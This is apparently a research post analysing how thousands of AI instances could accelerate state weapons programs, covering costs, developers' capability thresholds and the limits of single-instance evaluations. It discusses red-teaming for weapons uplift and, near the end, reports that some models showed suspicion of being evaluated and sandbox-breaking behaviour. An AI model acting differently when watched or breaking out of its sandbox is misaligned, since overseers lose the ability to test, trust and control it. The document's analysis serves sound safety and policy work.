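Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true. If AI made some of the work 12 times faster and the whole company 1.9 times faster, the affected work would have taken about 52% of the total time. The polls are too weak to put much weight on that percentage. But the calculation shows that AI can make staff much faster at some tasks and still only double the company's pace, if half their time was going to tasks that AI doesn't speed up.

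There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help competitors go faster. The Decoder notes that properly measuring the effect on researchers would take a controlled experiment comparing the same people with and without AI, which is difficult to organise.

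Still, a doubling is a large effect, and it happened while people were directing most of the work. METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The weapons argument rests on the same possibility in a different kind of program, and Anthropic's experience is good evidence that the possibility is real.

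### From AI research to a weapons program

Anthropic has doubled its speed, but that is no reason to expect the same of a weapons program, because AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up. AI experiments run on computers, often without anyone present, and produce numbers that another program can check. Anthropic also had better models than anyone outside the company, a vast amount of computing power and staff who were expert in using both.

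However, Anthropic is trying to do things that nobody has done before, whereas a state building its first nuclear weapon is repeating what other states did decades ago. AI may be more useful for well-documented work than for new research. If so, $s$ would be higher for the documented tasks, but physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set would take just as long.

The August report also covered fields with more physical work, where the estimates were much lower. According to Mowshowitz, one person Anthropic interviewed thought AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, the estimates suggested that language models had not yet affected the development cycle much, because of physical bottlenecks and because organisations had not redesigned their work around AI. Anthropic also looked at weapons development, energy, semiconductors, neurotechnology and nanotechnology. By Mowshowitz's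 summary, it was mostly too early to see an effect in these fields.

A figure from one interview is weak evidence, and people in these fields may underestimate what AI is about to do, as Mowshowitz suspects. But the results follow the order Amdahl's law would predict, with the largest effect in software and much smaller ones where people have to build and test physical things. Robotics and biotechnology resemble the physical side of a weapons program more closely than AI research does. At a speed-up of 10%, a ten-year program would finish about 11 months early.

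A doubling of speed is a more plausible guess for the program's desk work alone. If desk work made up 40% of the critical path and AI doubled its speed, the ten-year program would take eight years. If the program was waiting for its material the whole time, it would still take ten.

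## What AI labour adds to what a state already has

A government that wants more code written or more papers read can hire people to do it. Los Alamos and Biopreparat each employed thousands. If a state can hire people to do the same work, AI gives it little uplift, however much work the instances do.

One way to weigh this objection is to compare two versions of a program with the same budget. One spends part of the budget on AI instances, and the other spends that money on staff. The uplift from AI is whatever the first achieves beyond the second. If the sum is $16 million and an engineer costs $40,000 a year, the second version could employ 400 engineers for a year, so the instances provide uplift only if they do more for the program than those engineers would.

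This assumes that 400 suitable engineers exist and will take the job. If they don't, the second version has money it can't use, and even mediocre AI labour would help.

### Three kinds of program

A large program has thousands of specialists, and its government can usually train or transfer more, so it rarely lacks ordinary technical labour. It also has plenty of people who can direct AI instances and check their work. Its top experts are scarcer. If AI instances had sorted the defect reports that American plants sent to weapon designers, the designers would have had more time for work that only they could do. But ordinary engineers might have done some of the sorting too, so the gain over hiring them would be smaller than the total time saved.

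A moderately resourced program might have a few hundred technical staff, including a core who understand the main parts of the project and can recognise a wrong answer. Ordinary labour can be scarce because the country trains few engineers, industry pays them better, or the government trusts few of them with the secret. The core staff then do their own programming and literature searches. They could direct and check AI instances, but only in the hours they could spare.

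A small program without a core of experienced specialists is short of almost every kind of labour. AI instances could supply much of the ordinary labour, but nobody in the program could set them sensible tasks or notice a serious mistake. If the program could recruit one experienced specialist, that person would probably be more useful than a thousand instances.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites two experiments relevant to the small program. In the first, novices using language models were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks than novices with only the internet. In the second, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. So models can help people without expertise a lot with computer-based work, but those people still can't necessarily tell which of their answers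 are right. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the replies.

### The cost of 1,000 instances

Suppose a program runs 1,000 instances without a break for a year, and each writes 50 tokens a second. Together they write about 1.58 trillion tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, the cost in dollars is

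$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = 78{,}840{,}000.$$

That was the price of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 at $40. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper still. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $10. The hosting company Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.60.

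| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output of 1,000 instances for a year | Score on Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | $79 million | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $63 million | 74.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $10 | $16 million | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | $0.60 | $0.9 million | 15.7% |

Terminal-Bench-Science tests scientific work done on a computer. The Claude scores come from Anthropic, and the other two come from a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The cheapest model is also the weakest, but it would still cost the least per success if all the models used the same number of tokens per task. This advantage holds only as long as a computer can discard the failed attempts.

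The bill also includes the text that each instance reads. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, took 83 turns and wrote 120,000 tokens per task on a test of office work. Assuming an instance rereads 50,000 tokens at each turn, it would read about 35 times as much as it writes. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists K3.1 Pro's input at $2 per million tokens, or $0.20 for reused text, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is reused. With 90% reused, reading would add about $21 million to the $16 million for writing.

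The estimate also omits factors that would lower the bill. Instances write nothing while they wait for a simulation to finish or a person to answer. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists a 40% discount for work that isn't urgent.

The engineers' pay varies even more. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, assumes that an expert earns $20,000 a month. At that rate, 1,000 experts cost $240 million a year, several times as much as 1,000 instances of K3.1 Pro running without a break. But where engineers earn less than $37,000 a year, 1,000 of them would cost less than the instances. The instances would work more than four times as many hours, though an hour of an instance's work may be worth more or less than an hour of an engineer's.

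Checking the work could cost more than either. At 120,000 tokens per task, the instances would finish about 13 million tasks a year. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes per project. At that rate, checking every task once would take about 1,250 full-time reviewers, who would cost $50 million a year even at $40,000 each. Assigning the work is less of a problem, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand other instances.

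The economics are very different when checking costs almost nothing. Generous and colleagues imagine six experts looking for a new way to break a code. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million in assumed salaries. The paper estimates that generating and testing a thousand ideas with AI would cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI idea would be worth trying even if it were almost five million times less likely to work than the team's. These are rough figures for one favourable kind of problem, but they show why a state might buy very weak labour even when it could afford experts.

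### Speed, breadth and secrecy

To add staff, a program has to find, persuade, vet and train candidates, which took years for American weapons designers. A thousand AI instances can start the same day and stop after two weeks, and their output would cost about $600,000 at K3.1 Pro's price. A program could therefore use them for a short job such as two weeks of debugging, for which nobody would recruit a thousand engineers.

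Hiring engineers does have a lasting benefit, because they acquire tacit knowledge as they work. After five years, the program has a stronger core of staff, whereas one that rented AI instances has their output and whatever its staff learned from checking it.

AI also gives a program access to many specialties. A project may need a corrosion specialist for a week and a statistician for a day, and only a large program is likely to have both on its staff. Generous and colleagues cite work by Sourati and Evans, which found that important discoveries about materials took more than 50% longer on average when the people who knew the relevant concepts were connected only through a chain of several acquaintances. One model can draw on all those fields, though often less reliably than a specialist in each.

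Moonshot AI reports that in about two hours on an astrophysics task, Kimi K3 compared more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. The company estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. The task was to reproduce a known result, so the answer was easier to check than it would be in new research.

A state can't buy secrecy as easily as speed or breadth, because recruiting people leaves traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Recruits can also leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the program in a given year, the chance that someone exposes it that year is 63% with a staff of 1,000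 and 10% with a staff of 100. Using AI instances for desk work could reduce the number of people who know about the program.

The benefit doesn't extend to a production plant, which still needs workers and is hard to hide. AI could make some leaks worse, because instances are most useful when they can read files that a secretive program would otherwise keep apart. A spy with access to their computers could then copy all of those files at once.

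### Foreign providers and self-run models

A program that relied on a foreign company's model would lose much of this secrecy. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor their use, and its safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. A year of queries from a thousand instances could reveal most of a program's desk work to anyone who understood them, while an engineer who defects may know about only one part of it. The company could also withdraw access, and the program would lose all that labour in a day.

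A state that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids these problems because, as Inc. Russia notes, it doesn't have to send data to an outside provider. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model became available for this kind of use in November. Developers can't recall a file that others have already downloaded. Since 16 October 2026, China has required registration for exports of some AI technology, including open-weight models, but the rule doesn't apply to models published before then.

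Models that a state can run itself are somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Willison reports that in October the open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and the best closed model scored 58. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, where K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. Developers can also weaken a model in a dangerous field before releasing it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data, and that the released model solved 81% of the problems on one security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

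Hardware is the other limit. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. At an assumed $50,000 each, they would cost $3.2 million. One such cluster can serve many instances at once, so most states with a weapons program could probably afford the hardware, though export controls might make it difficult to buy. Even in the United States, money doesn't guarantee access. Generous and colleagues complain that US national security agencies lack the computing infrastructure and flexible procurement to use the best models widely.

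By commercial standards, though, 1,000 instances is a small operation. If they read as much as assumed above, they would process about 56 trillion tokens a year. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. DeepSeek capped free use that month because it was so short of chips and data centres, but a state would need only a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's capacity to run 1,000 instances.

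### Relative and absolute gains

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states may gain less from AI than other actors in relative terms but more in absolute terms. A 5% gain for an organisation that can build things may matter more than a doubling for one that can't.

The fictional figures below illustrate this reasoning for the three programs. A person-year is the work one person does in a year. The fifth column shows how much extra work each program could have got by spending its AI money on staff instead, given how hard it is for that program to recruit.

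| Program | Technical staff | Gain from AI | Extra person-years | Person-years from hiring instead | Uplift over hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Moderate | 300 | 40% | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Small | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Before accounting for hiring, the figures fit the review's claim. The large program has the smallest relative gain but the largest absolute gain, and its absolute gain would stay above the moderate program's unless its relative gain fell below 2.4%. After subtracting the work each program could have added by hiring, the moderate program has the largest absolute gain. This reversal holds only if the large program can recruit easily. If its extra work came mainly from giving irreplaceable designers more time, hiring would be a poor substitute and the large program could stay ahead.

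Person-years also don't measure how much the extra work matters. A large program that already has weapons might use it to maintain them more cheaply or to finish a new design a little earlier. For a moderate program, 90 person-years of work on the critical path could bring its first weapon closer. A small program might produce twice as many reports but still be unable to tell which ones are reliable.

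No controlled study has measured how much AI labour adds to a state weapons program. The trials cited in the review mostly involve novices, and the review recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for different kinds of user instead of extrapolating from one group. AI labour could plausibly add to a state program because it is more useful to people who can check and use it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

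A program can also use both hired staff and AI, whereas the objection that states can simply hire people treats them as alternatives. If a small program recruited a few experienced people, they could direct and check AI instances doing much of the desk work that would otherwise require dozens more recruits. Cheap AI labour would therefore make the program's first few specialists more valuable.

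## What developers' thresholds count as help to a weapons program

A developer that sets a capability threshold for help to weapons programs has to decide what kind of help counts. Replacing experts and speeding up a program are both sensible choices, and a model can do one without the other.

Suppose a model matches a leading specialist on the hardest judgements in a weapons program, but works no faster than the specialist and is useless at everything else. It meets a threshold for expert substitution, because a team that could never have recruited such a person can now attempt the project. But a state program that already employs several of these specialists would finish no sooner with the model, so it doesn't meet a threshold for accelerating state programs.

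A model may be unable to do any of the work for which states recruit leading specialists, but thousands of its instances can still write code, run calculations and search the literature while a weapons program's own experts set the tasks and check the results. If a ten-year program finished in eight years as a result, the model would have accelerated it substantially without replacing any specialist. The weapons argument is about models of this kind, so a developer whose threshold covers only substitution for specialists could accept the argument and still have no reason to act under its own rules.

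### From acceleration to substitution in Anthropic's policy

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in March 2025, had a threshold called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model would reach it if it could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs that had expert teams. Anthropic gave three examples: designing novel weapons, dramatically reducing technical barriers, and "substantially accelerating existing processes". Doing familiar work substantially faster therefore counted, arguably even if the weapon arrived no sooner, since a process can speed up without being on the critical path.

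An appendix to the same version gave a narrower working definition, which required the model to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This is close to expert substitution. Under this definition, AI help to a program whose staff were already world-class wouldn't count, however much time it saved, and neither would help to a nuclear program.

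Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold again in May. The table shows how the wording changed.

| Version | In force from | Whom the model helps | What counts as help | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, including faster existing processes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
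| 3.0 to 3.2 | February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help | Novel chemical and biological |
| 3.3 and 3.4 | May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Substituting for scarce specialists | Novel chemical and biological |

Version 3.0 no longer mentioned acceleration, but "significantly help" was broad enough to include it. Since version 3.3, to meet the threshold, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for the human expertise whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do the whole job, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

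Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. According to its footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities, and the "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The threshold has become broader in one respect. Version 3.0 covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the footnotes to version 3.4 also include weapons that could do comparable damage.

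### Whether the change was a clarification

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's explanation from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards published with its release. Anthropic regards the new wording as a "clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It also believes that past models fall below the new threshold for the same reasons it placed them below the old one.

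The appendix to version 2.1 gives the claim about intent some support. But Anthropic's point about past models would be true even if the threshold had become much harder to reach, because a model that can't significantly help an expert team can't replace that team's scarcest expert. The better test is whether a model could cross the old threshold and still fall below the new one.

One such model seems to have appeared within weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the new threshold, though the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from serious mistakes, to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons, and materially increase their chances of success.

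It is hard to see how a model could do that without significantly helping those teams. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Mythos 5 probably did meet the threshold in version 3.0, going by its plain meaning. Anthropic may have meant only substitution all along, but the published wording covered more than that.

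The company said it made the revision to more closely track the threat that concerned it. The policy states, without argument, that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. A lack of skilled people did hold back Iraq's nuclear program, which gives the claim some support. However, Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes weapons production as a process that often has many bottlenecks. If so, replacing one specialist might not be enough, and faster work at several bottlenecks could matter just as much.

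Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because the model had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could speed up a state program, whose experts could supply the ideas and judgement and catch many of the mistakes.

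Mowshowitz objected to the new wording in August 2026, arguing that substitution is a reasonable main scenario but that considering only substitution leaves out other ways a model could help. Mowshowitz also criticized the timing, because developers originally set thresholds to agree in advance on what to do when a model crossed one, and this works badly if they revise the thresholds as their models approach them.

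Mowshowitz nevertheless expects Anthropic to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos 5, adding new safeguards to the public version, Claude Fable 5, that restricted its use for advanced biology research.

Safeguards on use don't protect against theft, though. Under version 2.1, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require both stronger limits on use and stronger security. Under version 3.4, Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to do so alone. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. A state with a stolen copy could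 run as many instances as its computers allowed.

### State programs and known weapons

Anthropic's thresholds don't cover help to a state that wants to make a known weapon faster. Its separate threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers help to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups can already make these weapons, so AI would make little difference to them. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this reasoning, because making a task much easier matters even for people who could already do it. Much of the historical evidence concerns nuclear weapons, which have had no threshold of their own since version 3.0.

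One other threshold in version 3.4 mentions weapons development. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Aggregate uplift could in principle trigger this threshold, because the threshold concerns a whole team's speed. But a moderately resourced program may not have a large, top-tier team, and for now Anthropic evaluates AI's abilities only in AI research. It chose that field partly because AI's abilities there are easier to assess, and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

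OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve the same purpose as Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the lower one if it gave novices meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reached the higher one if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completed the technical work without people. Many instances working together could reach the higher threshold if they let experts do something the experts could not otherwise have done. They would reach neither threshold if they only helped a state's experts finish a known weapon two years early.

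Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework could more easily cover aggregate uplift. Its threshold concerned whether uplift to actors with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, judged against reference scenarios. Getting a weapon sooner could add to the expected harm, so the combined gains of a moderately resourced program might count, but those of a large state program would not. Both companies revise their frameworks, and later versions may differ on these points.

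### Whether the argument proves too much

A critic could say that the weapons argument is too broad, because if speeding up a weapons program is enough to justify special safeguards, nearly every useful tool needs them. Punched-card machines sped up the work at Los Alamos, and modern programs benefit from search engines and graduate students, but nobody treats these as dangerous capabilities.

Even Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this view. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Mowshowitz isn't very worried by figures of that size, since AI will speed up almost all mental work, but would be concerned by an acceleration of ten times or more. Mowshowitz worries most about people becoming able to do things they couldn't reasonably have done before, which is closer to substitution than to acceleration.

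The objection works against a threshold that counts any acceleration, but not against one that states a size and a baseline. Anthropic's 2023 baseline already includes computers and search engines, so they can't account for any difference between a program's progress with today's AI and its progress without it. To deal with graduate students, the threshold could count only uplift beyond what a program could get by hiring them.

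The critic is right that AI differs from earlier tools only in degree, but a tool that lets a program finish a weapon three years sooner deserves more attention than one that saves three weeks.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model reaches a threshold. In version 2.1, Anthropic explained that it measured risk relative to 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. Comparing each new model with the best one already available would isolate the effect of releasing it, but could miss cumulative gains. If five successive models each shortened a program by 10% relative to the model before, none would reach a 20% threshold measured against its predecessor, yet together they would make the program 41% shorter, since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59.

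The size of a speed-up also means little unless the developer says what it applies to. By Amdahl's law, AI could not make a whole program ten times faster unless it could affect at least 90% of the program's critical path. Tenfold speed-ups of separate tasks, however, might be common and still not shorten the program. Smaller speed-ups can matter more than they seem to. If AI made 40% of a ten-year program's critical path 1.42 times faster, the program would finish about 14 months early.

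### What an acceleration threshold would have to state

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a useful model because it includes a form of acceleration. The company would consider it met if AI progress became twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it had seen without much help from AI. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Anthropic means twice the progress in a year, not twice the productivity of each researcher. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar threshold, which a model would reach if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

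In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its version of the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This suits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway progress, but it would not suit weapons programs. Suppose trade sanctions would have delayed a ten-year weapons program by two years, and AI makes up the lost time. The program appears to be on schedule, but the state gets its weapon two years earlier than it would have without AI. A threshold for weapons programs therefore has to compare a program's progress with what it would have been without AI, not with its own past pace.

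As an illustration, a developer could set a threshold like this:

> A moderately resourced program with its own experts, running up to 1,000 instances of the model, would complete its first working weapon at least 20% sooner than it would with the same budget and only the AI models of 2023.

The number of instances is there because a threshold that mentions only "the model" invites testers to examine a single copy. The figure of 20% is arbitrary, and a developer could reasonably choose another, but without a figure nobody can say whether a model has crossed the threshold. With $T_0$ as the program's length under the baseline and $T_1$ as its length with the AI, the condition is

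$$\frac{T_0 - T_1}{T_0} \geq 0.2.$$

The same model could meet this condition for one program and not for another. In the earlier illustrative schedule, for example, faster design work helped only a state that already had the material. The developer would therefore have to describe several reference programs, with their staff, facilities and critical paths, and say whether meeting the condition for one of them was enough.

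Measuring only time would miss the improved chance of success that Anthropic counted as part of Mythos 5's help. Many programs fail, and $T_0$ has no definite value for a program that might never finish. The developer could instead compare the chance of having a weapon by a given date with and without AI. If AI raised a program's chance of success within ten years from 20% to 40%, that would matter even if successful programs took as long as before. This measure would also cover some of the help that a substitution threshold is meant to capture, because a team that could never have recruited the specialist it needed would have a chance close to zero without AI.

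A developer would have to estimate acceleration whichever measure it chose, since nobody can run the same weapons program twice, with and without AI. Anthropic can study its own staff and records when it applies its threshold for AI research, yet it says even that threshold has been difficult to put into practice. This difficulty is a reason to state the estimate as a range, and to act before the middle of the range reaches the threshold. Thresholds for expert substitution also depend heavily on judgement, so the difficulty of estimating acceleration is a poor reason to leave it out.

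## What tests of a single instance show and miss

A developer can apply a threshold only if it can tell whether a model has reached it. Anthropic accepts in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that access to the raw abilities of leading models could speed up state weapons programs. Measuring by how much would require tests that vary the amount of AI labour, but most published tests keep it constant.

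Developers mostly use four kinds of test: question sets, bounded tasks for an AI agent, expert red-teaming, and trials with groups of people. Anthropic used versions of all four when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

### Question sets

A question set gives every model the same questions and scores each answer separately. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, while experts averaged 22.1%. A score that far above the expert average is worrying even without an argument about sub-expert instances.

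Small differences between models mean little on such a test. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on Anthropic's version of the test, but after a recent update to that version, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%.

A question set fixes the number of questions, and nobody has to act on the answers. The score therefore measures an instance's knowledge. It can't show how many useful questions a weapons program's staff could ask in a year, or whether they would notice the 42% of answers that were wrong.

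### Bounded tasks

A bounded task gives an agent a job with tools, a deadline and a token limit. In one of Anthropic's bounded tasks, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Each had two to three hours. Anthropic ran two versions of the task.

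| | Standard version | Version with earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time for using tools | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Token limit | 1 million | 2 million |
| Separate attempts | 8 | 8 |
| Reports of past attempts to read | None | 8 |

In the standard version, Mythos 5.1 designed better sequences than three quarters of the people and beat at least 90% of them at prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted better than the best person. Anthropic compares the average of the eight attempts with the human scores, which fairly describes one instance. But a weapons program that could measure which attempt was best would use that one.

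The token limits in tests of a single instance are very small compared with what a state program could use. A thousand instances, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce a million tokens in 20 seconds.

The version with earlier reports is the nearest of Anthropic's biological tests to a group of instances building on one another's work, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But it also had twice the tokens and twelve times as long to use its tools, so nobody can tell how much the reports helped. The reports also came from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The same system card covers several agents working together among its tests of general ability, but none of its chemical or biological tests varies the number of instances.

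### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists use a model to work on a dangerous scenario and then judge how much it helped. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model gives specific, usable information, saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 3 means using the model is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 requires insights that few experts could provide.

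The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

This scale suits a threshold for expert substitution but is a poor measure of acceleration. Saving time earns a 2, and higher ratings require better advice, not more time saved. A model that saved every scientist in a program half the working week but never offered a rare insight could still get a 2. The ratings also come from people judging their own sessions, but a program could leave instances working overnight on jobs that no expert would have bothered to do.

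### Trials with people

A trial can show whether people do better with a model, which a test of the model alone cannot. Anthropic ran one on written virology protocols for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants using Mythos Preview, 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. None of the participants produced a complete protocol. It would be surprising if Opus 4.6 were worse than its predecessor, so some of these differences may be due to chance or to who took part.

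A trial like this fixes the users, the task and the hours. Because one person can read and check only a limited amount of output in a day or two, giving each participant a thousand instances would probably change the result very little, although a program with a hundred staff might use them well.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group ran an exercise with five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other teams beat one of these two on every measure.

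The exercise tested whether AI can close the gap between a generalist and a specialist. Because every team had the model, it couldn't measure how much AI helped either one. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

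Anthropic came closer to measuring acceleration with Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the new system card, reports that graders estimated the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If the teams' 16 hours count as two working days, the speed-up was 7.5 times with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times with Opus 5.5.

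Graders estimated these figures, and nobody checked them by doing the work without the model. No team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some of the time saved went into plans that probably wouldn't work. Sixteen hours of planning is also far too short to show what happens when people have to build something.

### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which requires a model to substitute for scarce specialists. Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas and tended to accept whatever framing the user supplied, so its answers to poorly framed questions were weak. Its plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when someone objected. It rarely invented citations but sometimes misreported what a paper had found. It also overlooked how errors build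 up over a long program, and its plans ignored limits on staff and laboratory space.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and deciding which technical details mattered. These weaknesses count much more against the model replacing experts than against it speeding up the work.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that time-limited automated tests may miss the risk from "improvements in general capabilities that make biological research more productive". This is very close to saying that single-instance tests don't measure the AI's total work. The company tries to cover this risk with expert judgement, which adds human assessment but still doesn't vary the amount of AI labour.

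Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but they had reservations about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts. There were only three ratings in chemistry, so replacing one expert could have changed the results considerably. The reviewers also objected that no independent body had assessed the finding and that Anthropic had added no new automated test for this threshold since May.

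The reviewers estimated that the people who did the RNA task had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model's budget was a million output tokens, which cost $50, and the reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours at those rates cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the model's budget, so the reviewers' estimate of the gap looks low, if anything. They asked Anthropic to give the model more compute or to show how its score changes with compute.

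More compute might well have raised the score, but it probably wouldn't have changed the finding. Mythos 5.1 had already done well on this task and failed to qualify because of its judgement.

Mowshowitz agrees with the finding on Mythos 5.2 too, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.1 does set marks for notable performance on individual tests, such as scoring above the 75th percentile of people on the RNA task. Mythos 5.1 passed several of these marks and still didn't count as crossing the threshold, so the final decision depends on Anthropic's overall judgement.

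Testing is also getting harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How scores change with compute

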